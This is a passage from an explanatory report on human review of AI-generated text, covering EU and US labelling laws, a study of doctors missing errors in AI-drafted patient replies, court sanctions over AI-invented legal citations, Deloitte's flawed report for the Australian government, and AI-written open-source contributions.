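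A modest change would be to keep a short internal record of who reviewed each text, when, and against which sources, with an exception for journalism. The supplement company would spend perhaps a minute more on each page, and an authority could investigate a complaint without relying on people's memories. Georgia's agencies already have to keep such records. For companies publishing health or financial information, the extra work seems small compared with the benefit.

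### Signatories, fines and enforcement

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 219 of them had signed the section on deepfakes and published text, according to the European Commission (2026). That was up from about 190 at the end of July. The 219 include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Fourteen entries are city branches under two agency names, McCann and Universal Media, so the total somewhat overstates how varied the signatories are.

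Several news sites have signed the Code, including 15min, Delfi and Lrytas in Lithuania and Dimokratia.gr and Eleftheria.gr in Greece. Large international news agencies such as Reuters and Agence France-Presse are not among the signatories. Media companies can qualify for the exemption through their existing editorial processes without signing, so they have less to gain from the Code than a supplement company does.

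Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Organisations that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission expects them to face more requests for information. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A small publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could in theory be fined €300 million. EU institutions face a maximum of €750,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them.

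No authority appears to have publicly fined anyone over an unlabelled text in the first four months, but an investigation can easily take longer than that. The early cases will probably involve texts with obvious errors, such as an invented quotation, because these errors suggest that nobody checked the facts. A publisher whose unreviewed texts happen to be accurate faces little risk of a fine.

### New York's retreat from mandatory review

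New York legislators first took a more direct approach. When the New York State Senate announced the FAIR News Act, a bill on AI in journalism, the bill required an employee with editorial control to review AI-made content before publication. The first two Assembly versions in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) each list workplace protections and a section on overseeing AI systems, but the third version has neither.

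The bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires only a label. News media would have to put a conspicuous notice at the top of content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The state attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

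New York exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. US copyright protects human authorship, so this exemption depends on how much a person contributed to the expression, whereas the EU's depends on whether a person checked the content. For example, if an editor verifies every fact in an AI draft and changes nothing, the story could go unlabelled in the EU but would probably need a label in New York. If she rewrites the draft in her own style without checking any facts, it would probably be exempt in New York but not in the EU.

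The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1 (Whittaker, 2026, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*). Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, supports it because newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like, and no outsider can enforce them. Union contracts can already impose some limits.

Opponents object mainly on free-speech grounds. In Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the state would be forcing news organisations to publish its preferred message, and that court orders could enable political censorship. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, worries that nobody knows how much AI help is "substantial". The R Street Institute's *A Misguided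 Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets. Mandatory human review would have avoided compelled labels, but it would have involved the state more in newsrooms' work, since a court might have had to decide whether an editor had read a story carefully enough.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the news bill, and had not announced a decision by early December. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. She objected that it applied to all such systems regardless of context and might be unconstitutional (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The news bill is narrower, but it regulates the press directly, so the constitutional objection could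 apply even more strongly.

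## AI-drafted replies to patients

A doctor's message to a patient has a single reader, so the EU's labelling duty for published text doesn't cover it. But the patient may act on it the same day, by taking a tablet or deciding not to go to hospital. Researchers have also measured doctors' review directly, by giving them drafts with known errors and counting how many they corrected.

### From the patient's message to the reply

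Many hospitals have a patient portal, a secure website where patients write to their care team about symptoms, test results or prescriptions. The messages arrive in an inbox in the electronic health record. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians deal with up to 20 messages a day and spend about 50 minutes in the inbox, more than a third of it outside working hours. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

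Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied the system at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands, which uses records software from the American company Epic. One AI model labels each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The software then combines the instructions for that category with the patient's message and details from the chart, such as age, allergies and current medicines. A second model, GPT-4, writes the draft. The clinician sees the draft next to the patient's message and clicks to start from it or from a blank page. She cannot send the draft with that click, because the hospital requires her to review it first.

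The clinician may then leave the draft unchanged, edit it, or delete it and write her own. The software logs her clicks and the time between them, so hospitals know a good deal about how often clinicians use drafts and how long they take, but the logs can't show whether she checked the advice.

### California's disclaimer rule

California's AB 3030 resembles the EU exemption. It has applied since 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a bulletin for medical regulators. The text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat.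 Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters don't need a disclaimer.

The clinic can leave out both the disclaimer and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A receptionist's check isn't enough. The law doesn't define a review, so a California doctor who spends ten seconds on a draft could plausibly claim to have read and reviewed it, and she doesn't have to record what she checked. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, require fact-checking and reject quick approval.

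The doctor remains responsible for the advice. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) says that doctors may use AI but must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably careful doctor in the same situation. This requirement may help a patient who has already been harmed, but it gives patients no warning beforehand, and they are unlikely to spot the AI text themselves. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Yan and colleagues (2024) in which patient advisers could not tell whether a person or AI had written 76% of the messages.

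There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A disclaimer that AI generated a message would mislead patients if a doctor had rewritten half of it. Hu and colleagues also describe a survey experiment with 1,455 people, whose satisfaction fell slightly when they learned AI had been involved. Like the EU exemption, the rule gives clinics a reason to pay for review.

AB 3030 on its own would let a clinic send unreviewed clinical advice as long as it carried the disclaimer. But under a second law, enacted on 30 September 2026, clinics may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function legally reserved for licensed professionals (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). Clinics may still send automatic notes that test results have arrived, but an unreviewed message telling a patient that her chest pain is harmless would presumably be illegal, even with the disclaimer. The bill's author, Mia Bonta,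 conceded that a human in the loop "is not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the drafts before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them.

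One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address it adequately, and seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis case, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

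The average doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so the catch rate *d* was about a third. It ranged from 25% for ketoacidosis to 35% for the errors doctors caught most often. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, an error rate *e* of 22%. The release formula gives 22% × (1 − 0.33), so about 15% of replies went out with a known error after a doctor had reviewed them. Under AB 3030, a clinic could have sent all of them without a disclaimer.

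These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without checking it properly. If 13 to 15 doctors left an error in and seven to nine of them changed nothing, between four and eight edited the draft and still missed the error. A doctor might add a kind sentence about the sick child and leave the stomach-virus advice in place. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would record her reply as a success.

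The doctors were far more confident than their results justified. In the survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Only one of the 20 doctors had corrected every error, so at least some of the 15 who thought the drafts safe had just sent a dangerous one. Surveying the doctors alone would have falsely reassured the hospital that the tool was safe.

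All 20 reviewers were qualified to write the replies themselves, which Georgia's standard requires of its reviewers. They could also change anything in the drafts, but their expertise and authority evidently weren't enough to ensure that they caught the errors. The typo was visible on the page, but a doctor could notice the ketoacidosis only by reading the parent's message as if nobody had answered it yet. Biro and colleagues suggest that automation bias, fatigue and the good quality of most drafts made the doctors less alert.

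### How far to trust a catch rate of one third

The sample was small. Five successes out of 20 on the ketoacidosis case are compatible with a true catch rate of about 11% to 47%. The study tested only four errors, so it can't establish which kinds of mistake doctors miss most, or whether four different errors would have given a much higher figure.

The setting could have made the doctors less or more careful than usual. They did not know these patients and could not hurt them, but they knew that researchers would look at their work. No comparison group wrote replies without drafts, and some doctors might have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway. The study therefore measures how many draft errors the doctors missed, not how many extra errors the drafts caused.

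Doctors may also become less watchful and catch a smaller share of errors if fewer than four in 18 drafts in an ordinary inbox contain one. Estimates of how common errors are vary widely with what counts as an error. Shan Chen's team (2024) had doctors assess drafts for 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and Hu and colleagues report that about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which a physician found errors in 57 of 100 real drafts. Many of those errors were departures from the clinic's normal workflow, and the researchers had taken half of the sample from drafts that software had already flagged.

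Suppose 7% of drafts are dangerous and doctors catch a third of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, 70 would be dangerous and about 47 of those would reach patients. The number would be lower in practice because doctors don't use every draft they receive.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

The first hospital trials, in 2023 and 2024, found low uptake. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of drafts. Overall rates in the other live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed ranged from 12% to about 18%, though one trial reached 35.8% in a follow-up period after it added nurses. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts between October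 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised the rate there from 12% to 20%.

Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 physicians in Groningen sent 919 replies. They started 58% of them from the AI draft, but only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although both had the same prompts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think the prompts may suit some specialties better than others, but they didn't ask the physicians.

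The New York software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Many portal messages, such as thank-yous, presumably don't need one. Each unwanted draft is one more thing to look at, and a hospital could avoid some of this work by not drafting replies to such messages.

Low uptake also limits the harm from poor review. If clinicians use a share *u* of the drafts, the share of all messages that get a faulty AI reply is

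*u* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

With *u* at 20%, *e* at 7% and *d* at one third, a little under 1% of messages get a dangerous AI-drafted reply, instead of almost 5%. The true figure could be lower, because clinicians probably discard the worst drafts, or higher, because a doctor who reads a wrong draft may repeat its mistake in her own words.

Real clinicians reject or rewrite more drafts than the doctors in the simulation did. In a trial by Afshar and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues summarise, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover 35 studies of drafted replies and conclude that adoption in live pilots was low and that nearly all drafts needed edits.

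The safeguard here is that clinicians are free to ignore the tool. It would weaken if managers set targets for using drafts, or if the drafts became good enough that clinicians used most of them. If clinicians used 80% of drafts and *e* stayed at 7%, *d* would have to rise from 33% to 83% to keep the number of dangerous replies sent to patients from increasing.

### Can editing take longer than writing?

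In July 2026, Dartmouth College announced that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. Its press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The evidence in the underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), is more indirect.

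The researchers trained their models on about 144,000 of the conversations and tested them on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. No clinician edited a draft during the tests, and nobody timed any editing. The hospital did not allow the researchers to use the models on live messages, so they compared the AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately.

An AI judge checked whether the draft contained the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. Missing content counted as text the clinician would have to add, and extra content in the draft counted as text she would have to delete. The best commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with a prompt describing what good replies contain. Its drafts included 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies.

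By those averages, a five-sentence reply would start as a draft of about 11 sentences. The clinician would keep two, delete nine and write three more. Deleting is quick, but she has to read all 11 sentences first, so the whole job could take longer than writing five from scratch.

Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two percentages into a single score and estimate that the best models would cut editing by 25% to 26%. A second clinician's reply, tested in place of the AI draft, scored 24%, so by this measure the best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's. The method assumes that a doctor will rewrite a draft until it matches what she would have said. In practice she may be happy to send a good answer that she would have phrased differently, though the 20 doctors in the simulation were much too willing to send drafts without rewriting them.

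Physicians at Groningen who kept at least a tenth of the draft took a median of 153 seconds from opening the message to sending the reply, compared with 157 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The difference could easily be chance. Those who used the draft spent less time writing (74 seconds instead of 88) but took longer to start (53 seconds instead of 34), presumably because they had more to read. Physicians who started from the draft and then discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. That fits Dartmouth's warning, though these may also have been the harder messages. The physicians chose when to use a draft, so none of these comparisons is a fair test of the drafts.

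Other results are similarly modest. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports a 2023 trial at UC San Diego that found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in reply times. The New York team measured a 7% improvement in response times, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a longer pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds per reply. Support staff saved 23 seconds per reply and clinicians saved three, which is one minute a day for a clinician who answers 20 messages.

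Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth paper, says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text. Most of this research used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may already do better.

### Less effort without less time

Stanford's clinicians saved no time in the 2023 pilot, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion improved. In the simulation, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Editing a draft is probably easier than writing a reply from scratch at the end of a long day, and the drafts often supply the sympathetic opening that a tired doctor leaves out. This is a benefit in a profession with a burnout problem, even if the drafts save no time.

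Part of the effort of answering a message is working out what could be wrong with the patient. If a draft spares the doctor that step, she will feel relieved, but she may also be less likely to think of a diagnosis such as ketoacidosis. This is only a suspicion, because nobody has measured both doctors' relief and how often they catch errors in the same doctors under different conditions. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a fall in reported workload as evidence that review is going well.

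A low editing rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the review was superficial, as Wang and Wang point out. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the varied editing in Groningen as a sign of safe use, but they didn't count the errors in the replies patients received.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Better drafts are the most obvious remedy. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the hospital's own system scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing. The study did not measure editing time or establish safety. Better drafts should lower *e*, but may also lower *d*.

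A more specific improvement is to have the model include questions in its drafts. In the Dartmouth tests, 2% of drafts from models with minimal instructions included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of the drafts and 34% of the clinicians' replies. One draft suggested a change of diet to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. Her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A prompt that listed the elements of a good reply raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%. Adding questions seems especially valuable because a missing question is hard to spot in a fluent answer, as the ketoacidosis case suggests.

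Shorter drafts take less time to read. In Groningen, replies took 117 seconds in total when based on short drafts and 198 when based on long ones, but the short drafts probably answered simpler questions. Shortening drafts can also remove important content. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models on past replies, the share of draft content that matched the clinicians' replies rose from 7% to 15%, but the share of the clinicians' content that the drafts covered fell from 26% to 16%. None of these studies tested whether doctors catch more errors in shorter drafts.

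Highlighting could direct a doctor's attention to the claims most likely to be wrong, such as a dose or a diagnosis. No trial appears to have tested this in patient messages. The experiment on antidepressant choices suggests that adding the AI's reasons may not be an adequate substitute.

The Stanford team has built a checker that finds up to five similar past messages, shows an AI model how clinicians answered them, and asks the model to look for errors in the new draft. In 100 drafts reviewed by a physician, it found 58% of the specific errors the physician had identified, twice the share it found without the past messages. However, the physician had not identified 56% of the errors it reported.

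A doctor who catches a third of errors and a checker that catches 58% would together catch about 72% if they worked independently. That estimate is optimistic because the two may miss the same errors, doctors may learn to ignore the checker after false alarms, and they may stop reading carefully when it reports nothing. Chen and colleagues didn't test the checker with clinicians, so its effect on *d* is unknown.

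There is even less evidence on training. Every participant at Groningen had to complete an online course before using the drafts, so there is no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that training in AI strengthens its benefits, but that work concerns diagnosis. It might be useful for a course to include the four faulty drafts from the simulation, because a doctor who misses a child's ketoacidosis in training is likely to remember it.

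Planted errors have proved useful for measuring how well doctors review drafts, though no study here tested whether regular planting makes doctors more careful. A hospital could mix messages from invented patients into the inbox and have the software intercept the replies. It would need about 85 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around one third to within ten percentage points, or more if a few doctors handled most of them. At Groningen's pace of about two and a half minutes per reply, 85 messages would take clinicians less than four hours in total. Mixed among about 1,600 real messages, they would make up about 5% of the inbox, compared with 22% in the simulation, and doctors would review them during an ordinary working day.

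## Court filings and consulting reports with invented citations

Unlike the doctors in the simulation, who faced no penalty for sending a faulty draft, US lawyers who file a faulty document in court can face fines, removal from the case and professional discipline. They had a duty to check their work long before generative AI. Yet since 2023, lawyers have kept citing court decisions that an AI tool invented, even at firms with written rules against it.

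### What a lawyer's signature means

In US federal civil cases, *Rule 11* requires at least one attorney to sign every written motion. An attorney who presents a motion certifies that existing law supports its arguments, as far as she can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The court can sanction her for failing to make that inquiry even if she acted in good faith, and her firm normally shares responsibility. An older version of the rule also treated the signature as proof that she had read the document. According to the official notes in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the drafters dropped this because the other duties obviously require reading.

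The American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. According to National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024), these duties include competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court and supervision of others. A lawyer must therefore understand reasonably well what the tool can do, and a partner must also oversee colleagues' use of it. The opinion is guidance, and courts and state bars enforce their own rules.

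By then most litigators had heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal court fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 over rulings that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had at first defended the rulings as real. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, recalls that the brief listed one of its judges among those who had supposedly decided one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

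### How five false citations got past three lawyers

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, filed two motions containing five false citations. The sanctions order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), describes what each lawyer did.

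William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his two supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added the citations without looking them up. Cranford checked these edits for grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, didn't read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday evening, focusing on the facts and the bold headings, and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

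The false citations came from a partner, although a common worry is that senior staff trust their juniors too much. Cranford did not usually check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford didn't expect him to, and relied on Reeves having already reviewed the text. Each motion carried the names of four lawyers, none of whom had looked up the citations. The names suggested more scrutiny than had taken place, as Georgia's named-reviewer labels can.

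Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented AI output in June 2023. Its policy required written permission from a practice group leader to use AI tools for research, and a full check of the results. Lunsford, who would have given that permission, never received a request. Reeves admitted that he knew the policy and broke it. The policy also relied on lawyers knowing when AI had been used. According to CFO Dive, the accounting professor Jack Castonguay advises reviewing AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. Cranford did not know that ChatGPT was involved and took its citations for a partner's edits, so a rule about checking AI output gave him no reason to check them.

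False citations were also rare. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to investigate. Its 28 lawyers on the review checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases the same Butler Snow lawyers had worked on, and found no others that were invented. A clean record can make checking feel unnecessary. Lunsford said that in over a decade he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. The judge, Anna Manasco, noted that Lunsford had not described any way he would have found out if Reeves had.

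Nothing in the order suggests that a deadline prevented the check. More than 20 hours passed between Lunsford's reply and the second motion. Manasco thought even a cursory look would have exposed the problem, and Johnson's lawyers reported it eight days after the first motion.

### What the judge ordered

Rule 11 did not apply because it excludes discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial. Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found that all three lawyers met this standard, including the two who hadn't known about the use of ChatGPT.

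The judge publicly reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also ordered them to send her order to every lawyer at their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She did not sanction two colleagues whose names were on the motions but who had not worked on them.

By sanctioning both supervisors, Manasco avoided making Cranford the moral crumple zone for his whole team. Her decision to release the firm, on the ground that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct, is more debatable. Butler Snow's general counsel told her that the firm needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify anything they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it. Butler Snow has since promised to check every citation before filing, whatever its source.

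### A firm with a separate citation check

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, already had a general citation review when it filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found that the motion contained invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the apology letter from Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich.

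Before using AI tools, lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules that tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review missed both the false citations and some apparently human errors. The letter doesn't identify the drafter or the reviewers, or explain why the review failed. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) counts about 40 corrections across several documents, including wrong volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. The court does not appear to have issued a sanctions order.

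Time pressure could plausibly explain errors in an emergency motion, though Dietderich didn't offer that explanation. It played a clearer part in a Delaware case where a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

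### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). A copy of the page from April listed 1,352, so the total grew by more than 60% in about six months.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, but he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgement call. The total includes people who represent themselves, so it doesn't measure lawyers' conduct alone.

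The list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. The Sullivan & Cromwell letter would not qualify by itself. The list also does not show how many filings used AI without any such problem, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Part of the list's growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully.

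National counts have risen too. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged fictitious citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by 13 April 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports that his count of suspected and confirmed UK cases reached 100 in October 2026.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

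In court, each side pays lawyers to find fault with the other's filings, but a consulting report usually lacks that safeguard. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

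The department published the report without noticing the errors. VTNews' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* credits Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, with flagging more than a dozen nonexistent references. Emails that DEWR later released show that a deputy secretary demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. On 27 August, more than seven weeks after the report came out, the journalist sent a second list of errors, about court cases.

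A corrected version appeared on 3 October and disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that these corrections were not enough, because the department replaced this version too, on 3 February 2026, "to address identified corrections".

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department declined to give the amount at the time, but CFO Dive put it at about US$60,000. Neither Deloitte nor the department appears to have said publicly who was supposed to check the references, so the failure can't be traced from person to person as it can at Butler Snow.

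The department does not appear to have announced any change to its contracts either. The closest step on record is that the Department of Finance asked Deloitte for more information, citing the agreement under which the government hires management consultants.

Deloitte and the department both said that the errors did not affect the findings. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. Much of the review examined software and business rules, and a false footnote doesn't make that work wrong. But a reader who finds an invented court judgment can't tell which other parts somebody checked.

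Butler Snow had made a similar argument in Alabama, pointing out that genuine cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions for it. She reasoned that reducing them would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations. Her reasoning applies equally to consultants who are sure of their conclusions.

### Do sanctions change behaviour?

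The fines Manasco reviewed mostly ranged from $500 to $5,000, and she took the number of cases as evidence that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. Eight months later, in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), another judge in her district, the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, quoted her order to a lawyer who had filed made-up citations.

The rising number of cases is weaker evidence than it seems that harsher sanctions have failed. If lawyers' use of AI doubled while the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations fell by a quarter, the number of cases would still rise by half. A fair test would compare that share before and after the sanctions became harsher, but nobody has those figures.

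Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) describes a New York lawyer, Steven Feldman, who submitted false material three times. The judge ended the case by ruling against his client, and in October 2026 ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false material.

Gordon Rees, a large law firm, repaid more than $55,000 in legal fees after one of its lawyers filed invented citations in an Alabama bankruptcy case. In September 2025 it adopted a policy requiring lawyers to have the citations in every brief checked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm faced a new accusation by February 2026. Although this was an accusation and not a finding, the policy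 had evidently not ended the firm's problems.

Harsher penalties can hurt clients, who suffer for something their lawyer did when a court ends the case. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach*, question whether severe sanctions are justified when false citations typically do little substantive harm, and want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. Manasco made a similar distinction, accepting that careful lawyers sometimes mistype a citation but finding that the three lawyers in her case had not tried to check theirs.

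Sanctions seem to change firms' written policies. Butler Snow and Gordon Rees both adopted policies of checking every citation after a court became involved, but those policies don't show whether their lawyers now open the cases.

### What it costs to open every source

None of these records gives the time needed to check a citation. The Morgan Lewis review's 2,400 citations in 330 filings come to about seven per filing. If it takes one minute to look up a citation and see whether the case exists and matches, checking them would take about seven minutes per filing, or 40 hours for all 330. If it takes ten minutes to read enough to confirm that the case supports the argument, the work would take a little over an hour per filing, or 400 hours in total.

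At an assumed $300 an hour, the quick check would cost $12,000 and the full one $120,000. Both cost more than a $5,000 fine, so a firm that cared only about fines might rationally skip them. The $55,000 that Gordon Rees repaid is more than four times the cost of the quick check. That check would very probably have caught all five false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*, because they led to unrelated cases or to nothing.

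Spot checks take less time than checking every citation, but they are less reliable. If one of 20 citations is false, a reviewer who opens five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If four are false, she has about a 72% chance of finding at least one. Reeves added four false citations to the first motion and one to the second, and a random check could easily have missed the one in the second.

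The quick check also misses real cases that don't support the argument. Specialised legal tools don't remove this problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but somebody still has to read the cited passage.

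Whoever adds a citation can check it most easily, since she should already have the source open. A firm could require her to attach the relevant page, downloaded from a legal database because a chatbot can also write a convincing fake. Cranford could then have quickly seen that Reeves's citations had no sources. A government department could write the same requirement into a consulting contract and ask for the source pages before paying the final instalment.

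## AI-written code in open-source projects and companies

The person who adds code can usually check it most easily, as with a citation in a court filing. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read, copy and change, and many rely on strangers for improvements. AI tools let a stranger produce a plausible change in minutes, so projects have started telling contributors to do the first review themselves.

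### How outside code reaches users

Suppose a student finds that a free photo program crashes when a file name contains an emoji. She fixes the fault in her own copy of the code and sends the project a pull request, a proposal to change particular lines. Automated tests usually run first. Then a maintainer, one of the people who can change the official version, reads the proposal and may ask for corrections. If he is satisfied, he merges it, and users get the fix in the next release.

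The maintainer has to judge whether the code works, whether it suits the program's design, and who will fix it if it breaks something next year. None of this is quicker when the student has used AI. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, wrote in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Wikipedia's volunteer editors face a similar burden.

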